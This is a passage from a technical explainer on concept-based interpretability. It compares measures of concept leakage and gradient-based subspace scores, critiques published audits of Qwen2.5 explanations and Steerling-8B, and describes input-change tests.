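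Accuracy also doesn't measure information that leaves the best guess unchanged. Suppose 90% of small, round objects are apples, and a leaked detail splits them into two halves, one all apples and the other 80% apples. "Apple" is still the best guess in both halves, so the surplus is 0, even though the scores carry an extra 0.11 bits about these objects.

The baseline can also be too low. Kalampalikis and colleagues used linear classifiers to find the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. When Parisini and colleagues trained linear classifiers on tasks that the concepts determined completely but not linearly, the classifiers reached only 69% to 86% accuracy. A model with no leakage and a more flexible predictor could score 100% on such tasks and appear to leak by 14 to 31 percentage points.

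Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, look for leakage in concepts that should be of little use. They work with the F1-score, which combines the share of a classifier's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first.
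2. Train one linear classifier to predict the label from the true value of the first concept and another to predict it from the model's score for that concept.
3. Subtract the first F1-score from the second, and count a negative gap as 0.
4. Repeat with the first two concepts, the first three and so on up to all k, then average the gaps and divide by Z, which is 1 minus the average F1-score from the true concepts.

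The result lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that for two concepts, the true values give F1-scores of 0.5 and 0.7, and the model's scores give 0.8 and 0.9. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.25. Z is 0.4, so the leakage is 0.25 / 0.4 ≈ 0.63.

Dividing by Z makes models comparable across tasks, but it inflates tiny gaps when the true concepts are nearly sufficient. If the true concepts give an average F1-score of 0.98, a gap of 0.01 counts as a leakage of 0.5. The early steps also pick up leakage between concepts, because a score that reveals a concept further down the list raises the F1-score. A checker looking for information from outside the vocabulary should examine the last gap separately, because both classifiers receive all k concepts at that step.

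### Counting bits

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure leakage as the information that the scores add about the label once the true concepts are known:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C).

Estimating it requires two classifiers, one that predicts the label from the true concepts and one that predicts it from the true concepts and the scores together. Both then need calibration, which adjusts their probabilities so that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Each classifier's average of −log₂ p over the test images, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label, estimates the corresponding entropy. In the parity test, the first classifier's average should be close to 0.8 bits. If the second's is 0.7, the scores leak 0.1 bits.

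Makonnen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with adjustable leakage. They varied the number of examples from 500 to 10,000 and the number of concepts from 50 to 200. As they reduced the leakage, the estimate fell in nearly all configurations, but how clearly it fell depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, gave the steadiest results. Random forests, which average many independent trees, often gave negative estimates that barely changed with the amount of leakage.

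The true leakage is never negative, but its estimate can be, because it is the difference between two entropy estimates that are each likely to be too high. An imperfect classifier leaves more uncertainty than necessary. Suppose the true entropies are 0.80 and 0.70 bits, so 0.10 bits leaked. If the two classifiers give 0.82 and 0.85, the estimated leakage is −0.03 bits. If they give 0.90 and 0.71, it is 0.19 bits. The experiments also compared only trends with expectations, so they don't show that the estimated number of bits is accurate.

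Parisini and colleagues examine one score at a time. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

CTLi = max(0, [I(Ĉi;Y) − I(Ci;Y)] / H(Y)),

and their interconcept leakage score (ICL) for a pair of concepts is

ICLij = max(0, I(Ĉi;Ĉj)/√(H(Ĉi)H(Ĉj)) − I(Ci;Cj)/√(H(Ci)H(Cj))).

Both measures need concept scores, true concepts and labels. They don't need extra classifiers, because the information can be estimated from the distances between neighbouring data points. In the parity test, the hard concept "is a 4" carries 0.11 bits of information about parity. If the soft score carries 0.30 bits, its CTL is the difference, 0.19.

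The main result comes from pairs of models that ordinary metrics did not distinguish. In one pair, trained on images of coloured 3D shapes, both models had 100% concept accuracy and 100% task accuracy. But when Parisini and colleagues replaced all the scores with the true concepts, one model matched a predictor trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 points short. CTL and ICL correctly ranked this pair and two others.

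Across eight datasets, the correlation with this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL. Parisini and colleagues write that CTL and ICL consistently outperform an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, which trains small networks to predict each concept from the scores for the others. Their table supports this for CTL, but ICL had a slightly lower correlation than the older measure on three of the eight datasets. The loss of accuracy is also an imperfect measure of leakage, as they acknowledge, because a model that responds well to corrected concepts may still leak.

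The values for individual concepts are more useful than the average. If one of 112 scores leaked the label completely and the others leaked nothing, the average CTL would be below 0.01.

Hard bottlenecks can leak, because a model's mistakes can carry information. Parisini and colleagues also assume that they cannot, and their scores for such models were close to zero. Suppose that half of all fruit is ripe, half is round, and roundness has nothing to do with ripeness. A model misjudges the shape of one ripe fruit in ten, always calling it round, and of one unripe fruit in ten, always calling it not round. It calls 60% of ripe fruit round but 40% of unripe fruit. Its hard score carries 0.03 bits about ripeness, while the true concept carries none. The formula of Makonnen and colleagues gives a higher leakage, 0.11 bits, because someone who knows the true shape can recognize the mistakes.

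### Checking for particular properties

A low CTL doesn't exclude leakage of properties that have nothing to do with the label, such as the angle of the camera. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective. It rewards each component Zj of the representation for containing everything about its concept Cj, but nothing penalizes it for containing more. In the worst case, Zj could encode the whole image. They therefore require minimality:

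I(Zj;X|Cj) = 0,

which means that once the concept is known, the input X provides no further information about Zj.

To measure violations, they choose a property N that is not among the concepts and train two networks to predict it, one from the concepts alone and one from the concepts and the representation. The uncertainty reduction ratio, I(N;Z|C)/H(N), is the share of the uncertainty about N that the representation removes beyond what the concepts explain. On one set of images, the property was an object's horizontal position, which helped to predict the label. The ratio was 35% for an ordinary network without concepts and 28% for a CBM. On the 3D shapes, a CBM's ratio was 18% for the floor and wall colours, which were relevant to the task, and 21% for the orientation, which was not. Both CBMs predicted their concepts with 100% accuracy. On the bird photographs, the ratio was 3.8% with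 or without a bottleneck.

The ratio only covers properties that somebody has labelled. Almudévar and colleagues note that real applications usually lack such labels, and suggest the Oracle Impurity Score as one substitute. This score had rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.90 with their ratio. However, Parisini and colleagues found that it was well above zero even for hard bottlenecks and varied widely when they repeated it on the same model. The comparison by Almudévar and colleagues included both unrestricted networks and models trained to remove leakage. The score may be good enough to separate such extremes but too noisy to choose between two similar bottlenecks.

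A high ratio also doesn't prove that the output uses the property. On the images with the horizontal position, Almudévar and colleagues tested a variant that passes only hard concept values to its predictor. They measured its representation before the step that makes the values hard, so it removed 28% of the uncertainty, the same as the standard CBM's. But the variant's task accuracy was 24%, compared with 99.9% for the CBM, because the variant couldn't use the information in its representation.

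Minimality is also stricter than output invariance. It rules out both leakage between concepts and scores that reflect the model's uncertainty. For example, if blurring a photograph lowers the score for "round" from 0.9 to 0.6, this violates minimality because the score changed without a change in the concept.

### Three cases with conflicting results

The measures can contradict each other even with enough data to calculate them exactly. In the first case below, the label is the XOR of two fair coin flips, and two scores for unrelated concepts each encode one of the flips in their second decimal place. In the second, the label is "small or round", and each of the two scores reveals both concepts. In the third, the label depends only on whether an object is round, which the model predicts perfectly, but the people who recorded the concept were wrong 10% of the time.

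| Case | Surplus accuracy | Average CTL | Conditional information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden coin flips | 50 points | 0 | 1 bit |
| Each score reveals both concepts | 0 points | 0.62 | 0 bits |
| Errors in the recorded concept | 10 points | 0.47 | 0.47 bits |

Only the first model depends on something outside its vocabulary. CTL does not detect this because it is computed for one score at a time, and ICL is also 0 because the two flips are independent. In the second case, CTL is high although the output depends only on size and shape. The conditional information is therefore better for testing output invariance, while CTL is useful for finding which score to distrust.

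In the third case, every measure indicates leakage even though there is none, because the model is more accurate than its annotators. The F1 procedure gives the most misleading result. With a single concept, a gap of 0.1 and a Z of 0.1, it returns 1, the highest possible value. Before concluding that a model leaks, it is worth having several people relabel a sample of the images to see whether the apparent leakage shrinks.

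Ambiguous images cause a similar problem that better labelling cannot solve. Lockhart and colleagues constructed data in which one class consisted of examples whose concept nobody could determine. Accuracy was 52% with hard concepts and 99.7% with soft scores. A score near 0.5 was correct for these examples and also identified their class. Lockhart and colleagues regard this as a legitimate use of uncertainty, but it counts as leakage when measured by conditional information.

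### When the estimates fail

Estimating information becomes harder as the number of scores grows. Suppose a checker has 1,000 images, each with 20 random yes-or-no scores unrelated to the label. There are more than a million possible combinations of scores, so nearly every image has a unique combination. Simple counting then suggests that the scores determine the label completely. For a balanced yes-or-no label, that would be 1 bit of information, although the correct value is 0.

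Better estimators reduce this error, but it still depends on the number of dimensions. This is a particular problem for concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. Parisini and colleagues chose not to subtract the information in a true yes-or-no concept from the information in such a vector, because the two estimates would have different biases. They compared only the vectors of different models. This comparison can show that one model leaks more than another, but not that either is free of leakage.

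Even for single scores, ICL's denominator is a problem when the scores are continuous. The entropy of a continuous score grows without limit as one records more decimal places, so ICL depends on how finely the estimator resolves the scores. Parisini and colleagues state that ICL always lies between 0 and 1, which is correct if the scores take a limited number of values.

Methods that train a classifier on the scores, often called probes, have the opposite weakness and can miss information that the scores contain. In the colour example at the start of this section, a linear probe can place only one cut-off on the score, so it identifies the colour at most 75% of the time. This amounts to 0.31 bits, although the score contains the full bit. A probe that can set three cut-offs identifies the colour every time.

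Mahinpei and colleagues observed something similar on artificial data, where the true concepts gave an accuracy of 74.5%. A network given unbounded scores reached 95.9%, and one given scores between 0 and 1 reached 89.5%. The function that squeezes scores into this range is reversible, so in principle it removes no information, but the information was probably harder for the second network to extract. Mahinpei and colleagues also tested a model trained to make its concept representations uncorrelated. The model passed the published tests of purity, but they could still predict each concept from the representations of the others, because uncorrelated variables can share a lot of information.

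A low result from one weak probe is weak evidence that there is no leakage. A checker can try several probes of increasing flexibility, and can add a control by shuffling the scores among images with the same true concepts. Shuffling removes the leakage, so any that is still measured afterward is error in the method.

All of these measures use the correct label or another property of the image, so they show what a predictor could learn from the scores. Output invariance concerns what the model's own predictor does with the scores. Makonnen and colleagues suggest a possible extension, which is to replace the scores with the predictor's output.

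A more direct approach is to replace the correct label with the model's answer Ŷ. If the model is deterministic, I(Ŷ;X|C) equals H(Ŷ|C), which measures how much its answers vary among images with the same true concepts. In the parity test, a compliant model gives the same answer for all images that show neither a 4 nor a 5. If a model answers "even" for 70% of these images and "odd" for 30%, and always answers correctly for 4s and 5s, H(Ŷ|C) is 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.71 bits. This model breaks the requirement whether or not its answers are correct.

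This calculation needs no probe, but it needs several images for each combination of concepts. With twenty concepts, most images would have a combination that no other image shares. There would be no other answers to compare theirs with, so a leaking model would pass.

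## Testing the output's gradients against the concepts

A test based on gradients needs only one input, instead of several images for each combination of concepts. Gradients describe how the output would respond if that input changed slightly, so they also cover changes that appear nowhere in the data. Barbiero and colleagues derived one such measure, the subspace score, from output invariance. It is 0 if small changes that preserve the concepts never alter the output, and 1 if the output responds only to such changes. Computing it requires access to the inside of the model, but no labels.

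### From gradients to a score

The gradient of an output lists how strongly the output responds to each number in the representation z. If the output is 2z1 + z2 + 0.5z3, its gradient is (2, 1, 0.5), so raising z3 by 0.1 raises the output by 0.05. Concept scores also have gradients, and a model usually has several outputs and several concepts. Stacking the output gradients as rows gives a matrix called the Jacobian of the outputs, ∇f, which has one row per output and n columns, one for each number in z. Stacking the concept gradients gives the Jacobian of the concepts, ∇c, which has one row per concept and the same n columns.

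A small change δ to the representation changes the outputs by about ∇f δ and the concept scores by about ∇c δ. To a first approximation, the change preserves the concepts if ∇c δ = 0, meaning δ is perpendicular to every concept gradient. Output invariance then requires ∇f δ = 0 for every such δ. By a standard result of linear algebra, this is true exactly when every output gradient is a weighted sum of concept gradients. The set of all such sums is the span of the concept gradients, or "concept space" for short. The score measures how much of the output's sensitivity lies outside this space.

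The share of the output's gradient that lies inside the concept space can be measured with an orthonormal basis, a set of vectors that span the space, have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Adding up the output's overlaps with each concept's gradient instead gives the wrong total when the concepts overlap with each other. Suppose the gradient of "small" is (1, 0, 0), that of "round" is (1, 1, 0), and the output's gradient is (1, 0, 0). Measured by the squared cosine of the angle between them, the output overlaps 100% with "small" and 50% with "round", which would put 150% of it inside the concept space. With the orthonormal basis (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the overlaps are 100% and 0%.

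A singular value decomposition finds such a basis for any Jacobian. It produces perpendicular directions of length 1, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the Jacobian responds to a change in that direction. Directions with a singular value of 0 have no effect, but rounding often makes such a value slightly larger than 0, so Barbiero and colleagues keep only directions whose singular value exceeds a small threshold. These directions become the columns of a matrix, Qc for the concepts and Qf for the outputs. The number of columns is the rank of the Jacobian.

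The last step is a projection. For one column q of Qf, the product Qcᵀq lists how far q extends along each of the concept directions. The squares of these numbers add up to 1 if q lies entirely inside the concept space and to 0 if it is perpendicular to it. Adding up the squares for all columns of Qf gives ||QcᵀQf||², which equals the rank of ∇f if every output direction lies inside. The score is the shortfall as a share of the rank:

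subspace score = 1 − ||QcᵀQf||² / rank(∇f).

Barbiero and colleagues prove that the formula gives 0 exactly when the concept space contains all the output gradients. Their proof assumes that the rank of ∇f is above 0, which excludes a common case, a classifier that outputs only "apple" or "not apple". Its gradient is 0 at almost every input, because a tiny change rarely flips the answer, and the formula would divide by 0. So a checker has to apply the test to the total that the classifier compares with its threshold of 1.5.

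### A worked example

Suppose the concepts are z1 and z2 and the output is 2z1 + z2 + 0.5z3. The concept gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which already form an orthonormal basis. The output's gradient is (2, 1, 0.5), with a squared length of 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 5.25. Its component inside the concept space has a squared length of 4 + 1 = 5. With one output, the rank is 1, so the score is 1 − 5/5.25 = 0.048. This is the squared sine of the angle between the gradient and the concept space, which is 12.6°.

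The part of the gradient that lies outside, here (0, 0, 0.5), is worth keeping because it shows where the violation is. If the representation consists of pixels, this part has the shape of an image, so a checker can see whether it is concentrated on the apple or on the grass.

A score of 0.048 doesn't show how much z3 can affect the output, because that also depends on the range of z3. If z3 ranges from 0 to 1, it can move the output by at most 0.5. If it ranges from 0 to 100, it can move the output by 50. The score also depends on the units. Recording z3 in units ten times as large turns the output into 2z1 + z2 + 5z3 and the score into 1 − 5/30 = 0.83, although the model computes the same thing. A score of exactly 0 stays 0 under any such change of units, but a score between 0 and 1 depends on how the representation is scaled. In the inner layers of a network, this scaling is mostly an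 accident of training, since one layer can shrink a number that the next layer magnifies again.

### Strong and weak dependence count the same

With several outputs, the formula gives every direction in Qf the same weight, however strongly the outputs respond to it. Suppose the model has two outputs, 2z1 + z2 and 0.01z3, and the concepts are still z1 and z2. The first output's gradient lies in the concept space and the second's lies entirely outside it, so the score is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The score would still be 0.5 if the second output were 100z3.

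The threshold for small singular values can change this completely. The singular values of the two outputs are 2.24 and 0.01. With a threshold of 0.05, the second direction disappears, the rank falls to 1 and the score falls from 0.5 to 0. A simple companion measure is the share of the gradients' total squared length that lies outside the concept space. It takes size into account and needs no threshold for the outputs:

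| Outputs | Subspace score, no threshold | Subspace score, threshold 0.05 | Share of squared length outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2z1 + z2 + 0.5z3 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 2z1 + z2 and 0.01z3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.00002 |
| 2z1 + z2 and 100z3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9995 |

The companion measure has the opposite fault. If the second output is the probability of a rare but dangerous diagnosis, even a weak response to the wrong information may matter a great deal, but the last column of the second row would hide it. Reporting both figures, along with the threshold, avoids having to choose between them.

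The test also ignores the size of the concept gradients, which can hide leakage. Suppose the second concept score is 0.001z2 instead of z2, and the output is 2z1 + z2. The concept space is unchanged, so the test score is still 0. But raising z2 by 1 raises the output by 1 while the concept score rises only from, say, 0.800 to 0.801. To a user, both concepts look constant while the output changes. A threshold of 0.01 would drop this concept direction and raise the test score to 1 − 4/5 = 0.2, which is arguably more accurate.

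### Passing by chance

The more concepts a vocabulary has, the larger the concept space and the more of any gradient falls inside it, whether or not the concepts have anything to do with the output. The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Take an output direction of length 1 and r random concept directions in a representation with n numbers. The squared length of the output direction is spread over n perpendicular directions, and since the concepts are random, none of these is favoured. Each receives 1/n on average, so the r concept directions together receive r/n. The expected score is therefore

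1 − r/n.

With 112 random concepts, as many as in the previous section's bird photographs, an image of 64×64 grey pixels has an expected score of 1 − 112/4,096 = 0.97. If the checker starts from a layer with 128 numbers, the expected score is 1 − 112/128 = 0.125. Reporting 0.125 without n would make the model seem nearly compliant, even though random concepts would be expected to score the same. Once there are as many independent concepts as numbers, the score is 0 for every output.

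Chance results also vary little between random draws. For a single output, the standard deviation is about 0.004 in the pixel example and 0.04 in the layer with 128 numbers. Dividing the score by 1 − r/n gives a more useful scale, on which random concepts would score 1. A score of 0.10 in the smaller layer becomes 0.8, which is hardly better than random.

Researchers who compare subspaces for other purposes take similar precautions. *Fisher-IRG* (2026) presents a method for finding the directions in a network that carry a particular kind of meaning, and tests whether repeated runs find the same subspace. Because the distance between two subspaces depends on how many dimensions they have, the paper uses the same number for its own method and the rival method it compares against.

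Even 1 − r/n can be too lenient a baseline. It assumes that gradients can point in any direction, but in a trained network they often lie in a small subspace. If all gradients lie within 1,000 of 4,096 dimensions, 500 random concepts from the same subspace have an expected score of 0.5, compared with 0.88 for 500 directions drawn from the whole space. A better control is to recompute the score with the same number of real concepts that should be irrelevant to the output, such as weather concepts for a fruit classifier.

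### Why a concept bottleneck model always scores 0

For a CBM, f(z) = φ(c(z)), and the chain rule of calculus gives

∇f = (∂φ/∂c) ∇c,

where ∂φ/∂c contains the sensitivity of each output to each concept score. Every row of the product is a weighted sum of the rows of ∇c, so every output gradient lies in the concept space and the score is 0 at every input. (A threshold that drops weak concept directions can push it above 0, as in the example with 0.001z2.) As with output invariance, this guarantee covers only the model's own scores.

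The apple classifier whose score for "round" dropped on grass shows that a model can have a subspace score of 0 and still depend on something it should ignore. Let z1 be smallness, z2 true roundness and z3 the amount of grass, from 0 to 1. The model scores "small" as z1 and "round" as z2 − 0.3z3, and its output is their sum, z1 + z2 − 0.3z3. The subspace score against the model's own concept scores is therefore 0. Against the true concepts z1 and z2, it is 0.09/2.09 = 0.043, which is still small for a fault that can change the answer.

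In practice nobody has a formula for true roundness, and a person's judgement has no gradient. A checker can instead train a second network to predict what people say about roundness and use its gradients in place of the model's. The test can then detect leakage, but it is also subject to the second network's errors. If that network was trained on the same photographs, with most of the round things on tables, it may have picked up the same dependence on grass, and the two networks would then agree because they share this flaw. Training the second network on photographs in which background and shape vary independently makes this less likely.

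For a pure bottleneck, then, a checker can skip the calculation against the model's own concepts. The test is more useful for models that have another route from input to output, or for explanations that are produced outside the model's computation.

### What a gradient cannot reach

Suppose the apple classifier ignores grass until it fills half of the background. More grass than that lowers the total, by 0.3 if the background is all grass. The total is then z1 + z2 − 0.6 × max(0, z3 − 0.5). For an apple on a kitchen table, z3 is 0 and the gradient is (1, 1, 0), so the score against z1 and z2 is 0. For the same apple on a lawn, the gradient is (1, 1, −0.6) and the score is 0.36/2.36 = 0.15. A checker who tests only kitchen photographs will find no violation, however many she uses.

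In a small experiment with two-dimensional inputs, Barbiero and colleagues trained a network to have a low score at a single point, (0.7, 0.8). The output and the concept were well aligned around that point, but not across the whole input space.

Testing more points helps but doesn't fully close the gap. Barbiero and colleagues describe interpretability as global when the local condition holds everywhere, but a model can meet that condition and still respond to a large change that leaves every concept as it was. For example, suppose a wheel has a mark on its rim. The input z is the total angle through which someone has turned the wheel, the two concepts are the mark's horizontal and vertical positions, cos z and sin z, and the output is z itself. A slight turn from any position moves the mark, so the output's gradient always lies in the concept space and the score is always 0. Yet a full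 turn brings the mark back to where it was and increases the output by 2π. The score stays at 0 even with additional inputs that affect neither the mark nor the output, so the model isn't passing by chance.

A score clearly above 0 is more conclusive, because it means there is a direction in which the output changes but the concepts don't, at least for small steps. Gradients don't show how far one can go in that direction or whether the result is still a realistic input.

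### Chain-of-thought explanations in Qwen2.5

Barbiero and colleagues applied the test to two language models. The first was Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba. They prompted it repeatedly for a prediction and a chain-of-thought explanation, which is the series of reasoning steps a model writes out along with its answer. If these steps were a complete account of how the model reached its answer, the gradients of the prediction should lie in the space spanned by the gradients of the explanation. The violation was consistently above 0.8. They conclude that the information used to generate the next token is largely independent of the information in the explanation.

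It's hard to say whether this follows, because the paper does not report the size of the model, the number of prompts, the number n or, most importantly, how it defined the gradients of an explanation. An explanation is text, which has no gradient, because small changes in the representation leave every word the same until one suddenly changes. The paper must have used some numerical stand-in for the words, and different stand-ins test different things.

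One candidate is the probability that the model assigns to each word of its explanation, with gradients taken with respect to the prompt. With this choice, a perfectly faithful model that writes its explanation and then reads the answer from the written words could score close to 1. When the words are held fixed, a small change in the prompt hardly affects this model's answer, so the gradient of the answer is close to 0. But the subspace score does not depend on the gradient's size. It would measure any remaining direct influence from the prompt, however small, and that influence might well lie outside the explanation's space.

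Another candidate is the internal vectors that the model computes while it writes the explanation. These contain thousands of numbers for every word, so a longer explanation would span a larger space and get a better (lower) score just because of its length.

The chance level is missing too, and without it the published figure is compatible with either a connection between the explanation and the output or less overlap than chance. Qwen2.5 models have between 896 and 8,192 numbers per token, depending on their size. Suppose the model is the version with 7 billion parameters, which has 3,584, that z is the vector for a single token, and that the score was 0.85. If the explanation supplied 100 independent directions, random directions would have scored 0.97. The explanation would then contain 15% of the output's sensitivity where chance predicts 3%, which is evidence of a connection. If it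 supplied 1,000 directions, random directions would have scored 0.72, so the explanation would contain less of the output's sensitivity than chance predicts.

The test uses the probabilities of the next token, which depend on grammar, punctuation and formatting as well as on the substance of the answer. A sensible explanation would leave out details such as the likelihood of a comma. A fairer test would compare only the competing answers, for example by using the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no".

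Barbiero and colleagues also conclude, more modestly, that a chain of thought alone isn't sufficient for interpretability. That seems right, but the support comes mainly from earlier studies they cite, which found that such explanations can be unfaithful. The violation above 0.8 adds little to those studies because the gradients aren't defined and there is no baseline.

### Supervised concepts in Steerling-8B

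The second model, Steerling-8B, is a language model from Guide Labs with 8 billion parameters and concepts built into its computation. According to *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, it splits its internal vectors into three pathways: about 33,000 supervised concepts, about 100,000 concepts that the model discovered by itself, and a residual for whatever remains. The model adds the three parts together before each prediction. The supervised concepts come from an automated pipeline that labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text, according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Guide Labs calls the residual a small correction term.

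Barbiero and colleagues asked how many of the supervised concepts a next-token prediction effectively depends on. They ranked the concepts by how active they were, kept the top K, and measured how far the prediction's gradients lay outside the space of those K concepts. This violation fell quickly as K grew, dropping below 0.1 at about 500 concepts, or 1.5% of the supervised ones. When they repeated the analysis with all but the 16 most active concepts switched off, the violation followed √(1 − K/16) exactly for K below 16 and fell to the limit of numerical precision at K = 16.

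That curve reveals something about the measurement. With 16 independent concepts active and nothing else, the outputs respond to 16 directions. Keeping K of the concepts covers K of these directions, so ||QcᵀQf||² = K and the formula gives 1 − K/16, without a square root:

| Concepts kept | Score by the formula | Reported curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
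| 15 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

The plotted quantity therefore appears to be the square root of the published score. Both are 0 for a compliant model and 1 for a maximal violation, but they differ in between. On this reading, the violation of 0.1 at 500 concepts corresponds to a score of 0.01, so the result is stronger than it looks. If the same applies to Qwen2.5, its 0.8 corresponds to 0.64.

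The result for 500 concepts is also far from what random directions would produce. Models with 8 billion parameters commonly have around 4,096 numbers per token. At that width, 500 random directions have an expected score of 0.88, or 0.94 after taking the square root. If z covers more than one token, n is larger and the chance level is higher still. (The opposite holds for the full vocabulary. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 independent directions, so 33,000 concepts would probably fill it, and any output at all would pass. Only the results for small K are informative.)

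The result is less clear against the more demanding baseline. The state from which the model predicts may respond to only a limited number of directions, all of which may lie in the space of the active concepts. If there are 505 such directions, any 500 independent concepts from that space give √(1 − 500/505) = 0.10, whether or not they are the most active ones. The curve would then mainly reflect the number of directions. Repeating the test with 500 randomly chosen supervised concepts would show whether it matters which concepts are used, but Barbiero and colleagues report no such run.

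#### What the calculation leaves out

Computing gradients for every token in the vocabulary would be slow, so Barbiero and colleagues used the gradients of the model's last internal state instead. In the code that Guide Labs released, a single linear layer turns this state into a score for each token. A linear layer can't introduce new directions, so the substitution is safe if the violation is exactly 0. It is less safe if the violation is small but not 0, because the violation is an average over all the directions of the state. Suppose the state responds to 500 directions, 495 inside the concept space and 5 outside. The violation is 0.01, or 0.1 after the square root. But if the choice between "yes" and "no" in some sentence depends only on those 5 directions, the violation for that choice is 1.

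They also replaced the exact rank with an effective rank, the number of directions needed to account for 99.9% of the total squared size of the gradients. This is a threshold like the one above. For the outputs 2z1 + z2 and 0.01z3, the second direction accounts for 0.002% of the total, so the rule would drop it and return 0 instead of 0.5. In a language model, the next linear layer could magnify a dropped direction.

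A bigger gap is that the test may have left out the other two pathways. Barbiero and colleagues say they excluded the unsupervised concepts from the computation. If this means they removed those concepts from the state whose gradients they took, then that state was computed almost entirely from supervised concepts, and by the chain rule its score had to approach 0 once K was large enough, just as it does for a CBM. The masked run supports this interpretation. Its violation vanished at exactly 16 concepts, which could hardly have happened if the discovered concepts or the residual had still been contributing.

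Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the model's predictions "are substantially mediated by human-supervised concepts". Under this interpretation, the audit supports that claim only for the supervised part of the model. About 101,000 discovered concepts also feed into a normal prediction, and the test doesn't measure how much they contribute. A further test could compare the gradients of the complete state, including all three parts, with the supervised concepts alone. If the score was still low, that would be good evidence for the broader claim.

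If the 500 most active concepts are selected afresh for each prediction, as the ranking suggests, consecutive tokens may depend on largely different sets. A person who wanted to understand the model would then have to deal with many more than 500 concepts in total. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that even 500 are too many to inspect or steer directly, which is why they tried 16. That run made the model's predictions worse, and they don't propose it for practical use. They regard the exact match with the curve as confirmation that the masked model depends on exactly 16 concepts. The match does confirm that the masking worked, but it doesn't show that the concepts are correctly labelled or free of leaked information, because any state computed from 16 independent scores would produce the same curve.

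Barbiero and colleagues describe a sharp contrast between the two models, with explanations that are largely unconnected to the prediction in Qwen2.5 and concepts that drive it in Steerling-8B. The contrast may be real, since Steerling-8B computes its predictions partly from its concepts and Qwen2.5 has no comparable step. But the two figures don't measure its size, because one comes from an unspecified number of directions in a text and the other from 500 directions in a model whose prediction apparently lacked part of its usual input. A fair comparison would use the same number of concept directions relative to n, the same rule for the rank, and a random baseline for each model.

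## Testing with changed inputs and edited concepts

Gradients can miss a dependence that begins only above a threshold, as with the classifier that ignored grass until grass filled half of the background. A simpler example is the model f = z1 + max(0, z3 − 1), where z1 is the only concept. At z3 = 0, the model's subspace score is 0, but raising z3 to 3 adds 2 to the output while the concept stays the same. To find this violation, a checker has to change z3 and compare the outputs.

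She also has to try large enough values of z3. If she tries only values between 0 and 1, she sees no change in the output. If she draws values evenly from 0 to 4, the output changes in 75% of the trials, and the average shift over all trials is 1.125.

There are two ways to test for information invariance. An input test changes the input without changing the concepts, and the output should stay the same. A concept test edits the concept scores while holding the input fixed, and the output should respond as the new scores imply.

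### Changing the input

An input test has four steps:

1. Choose inputs from the range that the claim covers.
2. Choose changes that people agree preserve the concepts. For photographs these could be a rotation, a new background or, if colour isn't a concept, a new colour. For text, a paraphrase is the usual choice.
3. Apply each change, and record the share of answers that change and the average size of the shift in the score behind the answer.
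4. Repeat this with a control change that does alter a concept, such as squashing the apple flat.

The two numbers in step 3 can differ a lot. Suppose five apples on a table have totals of 1.95, 1.90, 1.85, 1.70 and 1.60, and moving them to grass lowers each total by 0.3. The last two drop below the threshold of 1.5, so 40% of the answers change. If all five totals had been above 1.8, no answer would have changed, although the model would depend on grass just as much. The average should use the absolute size of each shift, because otherwise increases and decreases could cancel out and hide the background's effect.

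The control is necessary because a model that always answers "apple" passes every input test. Its output never changes, so it satisfies output invariance, but it is useless. If squashing the apples changes 90% of the answers and a new background changes none, the test could have detected a dependence on the background and didn't. If neither change affects the answers, the result is uninformative.

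Models that answer partly at random, as language models often do, also need to be run more than once on the same input for comparison. If a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time and one fixed alternative otherwise, two runs on the same input disagree 18% of the time. A paraphrase that changes 18% of the answers would then have no measurable effect.

Barbiero and colleagues ran a small test in which the right result was obvious. They made copies of a handwritten digit with increasing amounts of red and showed pairs of copies side by side to Moondream2 and Qwen2, two models that take images and text. Each model had to say which copy was redder. Swapping left and right doesn't make either copy redder, but it changed some of the answers. They used the majority of three responses for each pair, which makes random variation a less likely explanation.

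### When an input test misleads

An edit can alter a concept without the checker noticing. In a photograph of an apple, replacing the kitchen with a lawn may also remove the mug that showed how small the apple was. Someone who sees only the new photograph might judge the apple to be larger, and a changed answer would then be correct. Paraphrases have the same problem, since "the drug may reduce pain" and "the drug reduces pain" make different claims. One precaution is to have the concepts in the edited version rated by people who never saw the original.

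The edit may also leave traces, such as a hard edge around an apple pasted onto grass, and the model may respond to the edge. To measure this, a checker can cut out the same apples and paste them onto a different kitchen table. If that changes 15% of the answers and pasting them onto grass changes 40%, the difference of 25 points is a better estimate of the effect of the grass than the full 40 points.

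Tests that vary one thing at a time can miss faults that appear only when changes are combined. Suppose a model fails only when an apple lies on grass in dim light. It would pass a test that varies the background in daylight and another that varies the lighting on the kitchen table. Testing every combination would bring back the long tables of cases that concepts were supposed to avoid.

A failed test can therefore establish a violation, but a passed test only puts an upper limit on how common violations are under the changes tried. If the model's answer stays the same for all of 100 randomly chosen photographs, the true rate of violations could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 1,000 photographs, the limit falls to 0.3%.

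### Do concept scores use the right part of an image?

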